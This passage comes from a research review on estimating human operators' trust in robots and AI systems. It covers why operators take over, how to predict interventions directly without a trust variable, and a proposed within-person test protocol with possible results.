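Operators who were asked why they intervened gave reasons that varied with their experience and the job. According to *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices stepped in when the robot stopped or clearly made no progress, while experienced operators gave it more time and stepped in when it was inefficient. One expert admitted that the robot would probably have corrected itself. In the search and rescue missions of *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), operators sometimes took over to reach a priority area faster, or because they thought they could better judge when an area was finished.

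Some reasons for taking over can be found in the robot's own data. *Q-OIL* (2026) reports that eight people who supervised a simulated robot in training tended to take over when its progress had stalled. An estimator that included progress could distinguish a reaction to a stalled robot from a general loss of trust without questioning the operator. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52–70% of cases, so an intervention is weak evidence that the robot was about to fail.

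Operators also have reasons for not intervening, which a menu shown after takeovers can't record. In pilot experiments for *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting* (2024), operators monitored conversations between a user and an automated listener. Nearly half of them never took over, even during long silences. The researchers suspected that the operators were unfamiliar with the system, thought it rude to interrupt, or could not tell when to step in, none of which is trust. A machine could occasionally ask about an attempt that the operator left alone, though this would add another interruption.

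Stated reasons can be unreliable because people may pick the first item on the menu, or give a reason afterwards for a decision they made on impulse. A log can at least record the facts around each takeover reliably. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends recording who was in control, when control changed hands and why each attempt ended. It also warns that fewer interventions are not an improvement if failures increase.

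### Predicting interventions without a trust variable

Designers who only need to know whether the operator will step in can predict that directly from the difficulty of the object, recent successes and failures, the robot's progress and the number of earlier requests. This removes the definitional circularity, because the model no longer infers trust.

Some trust models already come close to predicting reliance directly. *Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation* (2024) showed participants videos of driving and counted a failure to intervene as over-trust when the AI was performing worse than a human would. The model predicted over-trust at the next step with 97.8% accuracy. Renaming "over-trust" as "no intervention" would not change that figure.

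Published comparisons seldom include a good direct predictor. *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021) found that a model with trust predicted drivers' takeovers better than one without it, but the model without trust treated a driver's confidence in the car as constant, as did the one in Chen and colleagues' comparison. A predictor that used the car's recent record would be a stronger baseline.

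Feedback remains a problem for direct prediction, because a robot can still get stuck on a forecast that is too high. Algorithms that explore can avoid this. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt and Chen, 2023) uses a contextual bandit to learn which form of support helps each person, starting with no information about them. The bandit has no trust variable, and it keeps gathering evidence because it tries options whose value is still uncertain. In a robot, this exploration would need the same safety limits as randomized attempts.

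### A test protocol

*Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 101 studies that tested such models in experiments, and notes that trust models seldom influence what robots do. Many estimators have therefore never been used on data that they helped to produce. A test of the whole loop could start from the earlier test of trust against other labels. For the shelf task, it could go as follows.

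1. **Fix the models.** Fit the trust estimator on one group of operators and freeze it. On the same data, fit a running count of the robot's successes and failures and a direct predictor of interventions.
2. **Use two allocation policies.** Each new operator works with a robot that follows the trust threshold and with one that asks for help at random equally often. Half of the operators start with each robot. The first robot also tries a few low-belief objects at random.
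3. **Make trust change.** In some blocks, the robot's success rate at hard objects drops from 75% to 50%.
4. **Ask briefly.** Most operators answer three questions at random times, and the others answer only at the end.
5. **Compare within each person.** Subtract each operator's average from both the ratings and the estimates, then see whether the two rise and fall together under each policy.
6. **Compare the models.** Test which model best predicts interruptions of the randomly chosen attempts, and which best predicts ratings.

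The fifth step would compare people with themselves instead of comparing pooled medians. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* also compared pooled medians, with 16 people and ratings averaged over three trials. Comparing people with themselves also avoids a problem that Dagdanov and colleagues raise, which is that the steps on a rating scale may mean different things to different people.

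With 20 ratings from each of 30 operators, chance alone would rarely produce an average within-person correlation above 0.1. Successive ratings resemble each other, so chance could produce larger correlations, but 0.3 would still be clearly above chance.

If the models keep learning during the test, each should learn only from operators who worked under its own policy. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) recommends this separation for tests of recommender systems. Without it, the trust-aware robot would learn from the other robot's random requests and perform better in the test than it would alone.

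Part of this protocol has a precedent. Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, had 42 people watch 30 videos of an automated car per session. Participants said in each video whether they would take over, and rated their trust 21 times. Those who first saw ten failures and those who first saw ten successes both soon adjusted their ratings to the car's actual accuracy, but the two groups' takeover decisions still differed. An estimator that used only takeovers would have missed how quickly the ratings adjusted. The participants could not control the car, and it did not adapt to them, so the study did not test feedback.

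The protocol could produce several results, each with a different consequence for the design:

| Result | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The estimate follows ratings within people under both policies and does better than the count | Designers can call it an estimate of trust for this task |
| It follows ratings only when requests are random | Feedback distorts it, so it needs more random attempts or ratings during use |
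| It predicts interruptions but does not follow ratings | It measures a tendency to intervene |
| The count or the direct predictor does as well | The robot does not need the trust variable |
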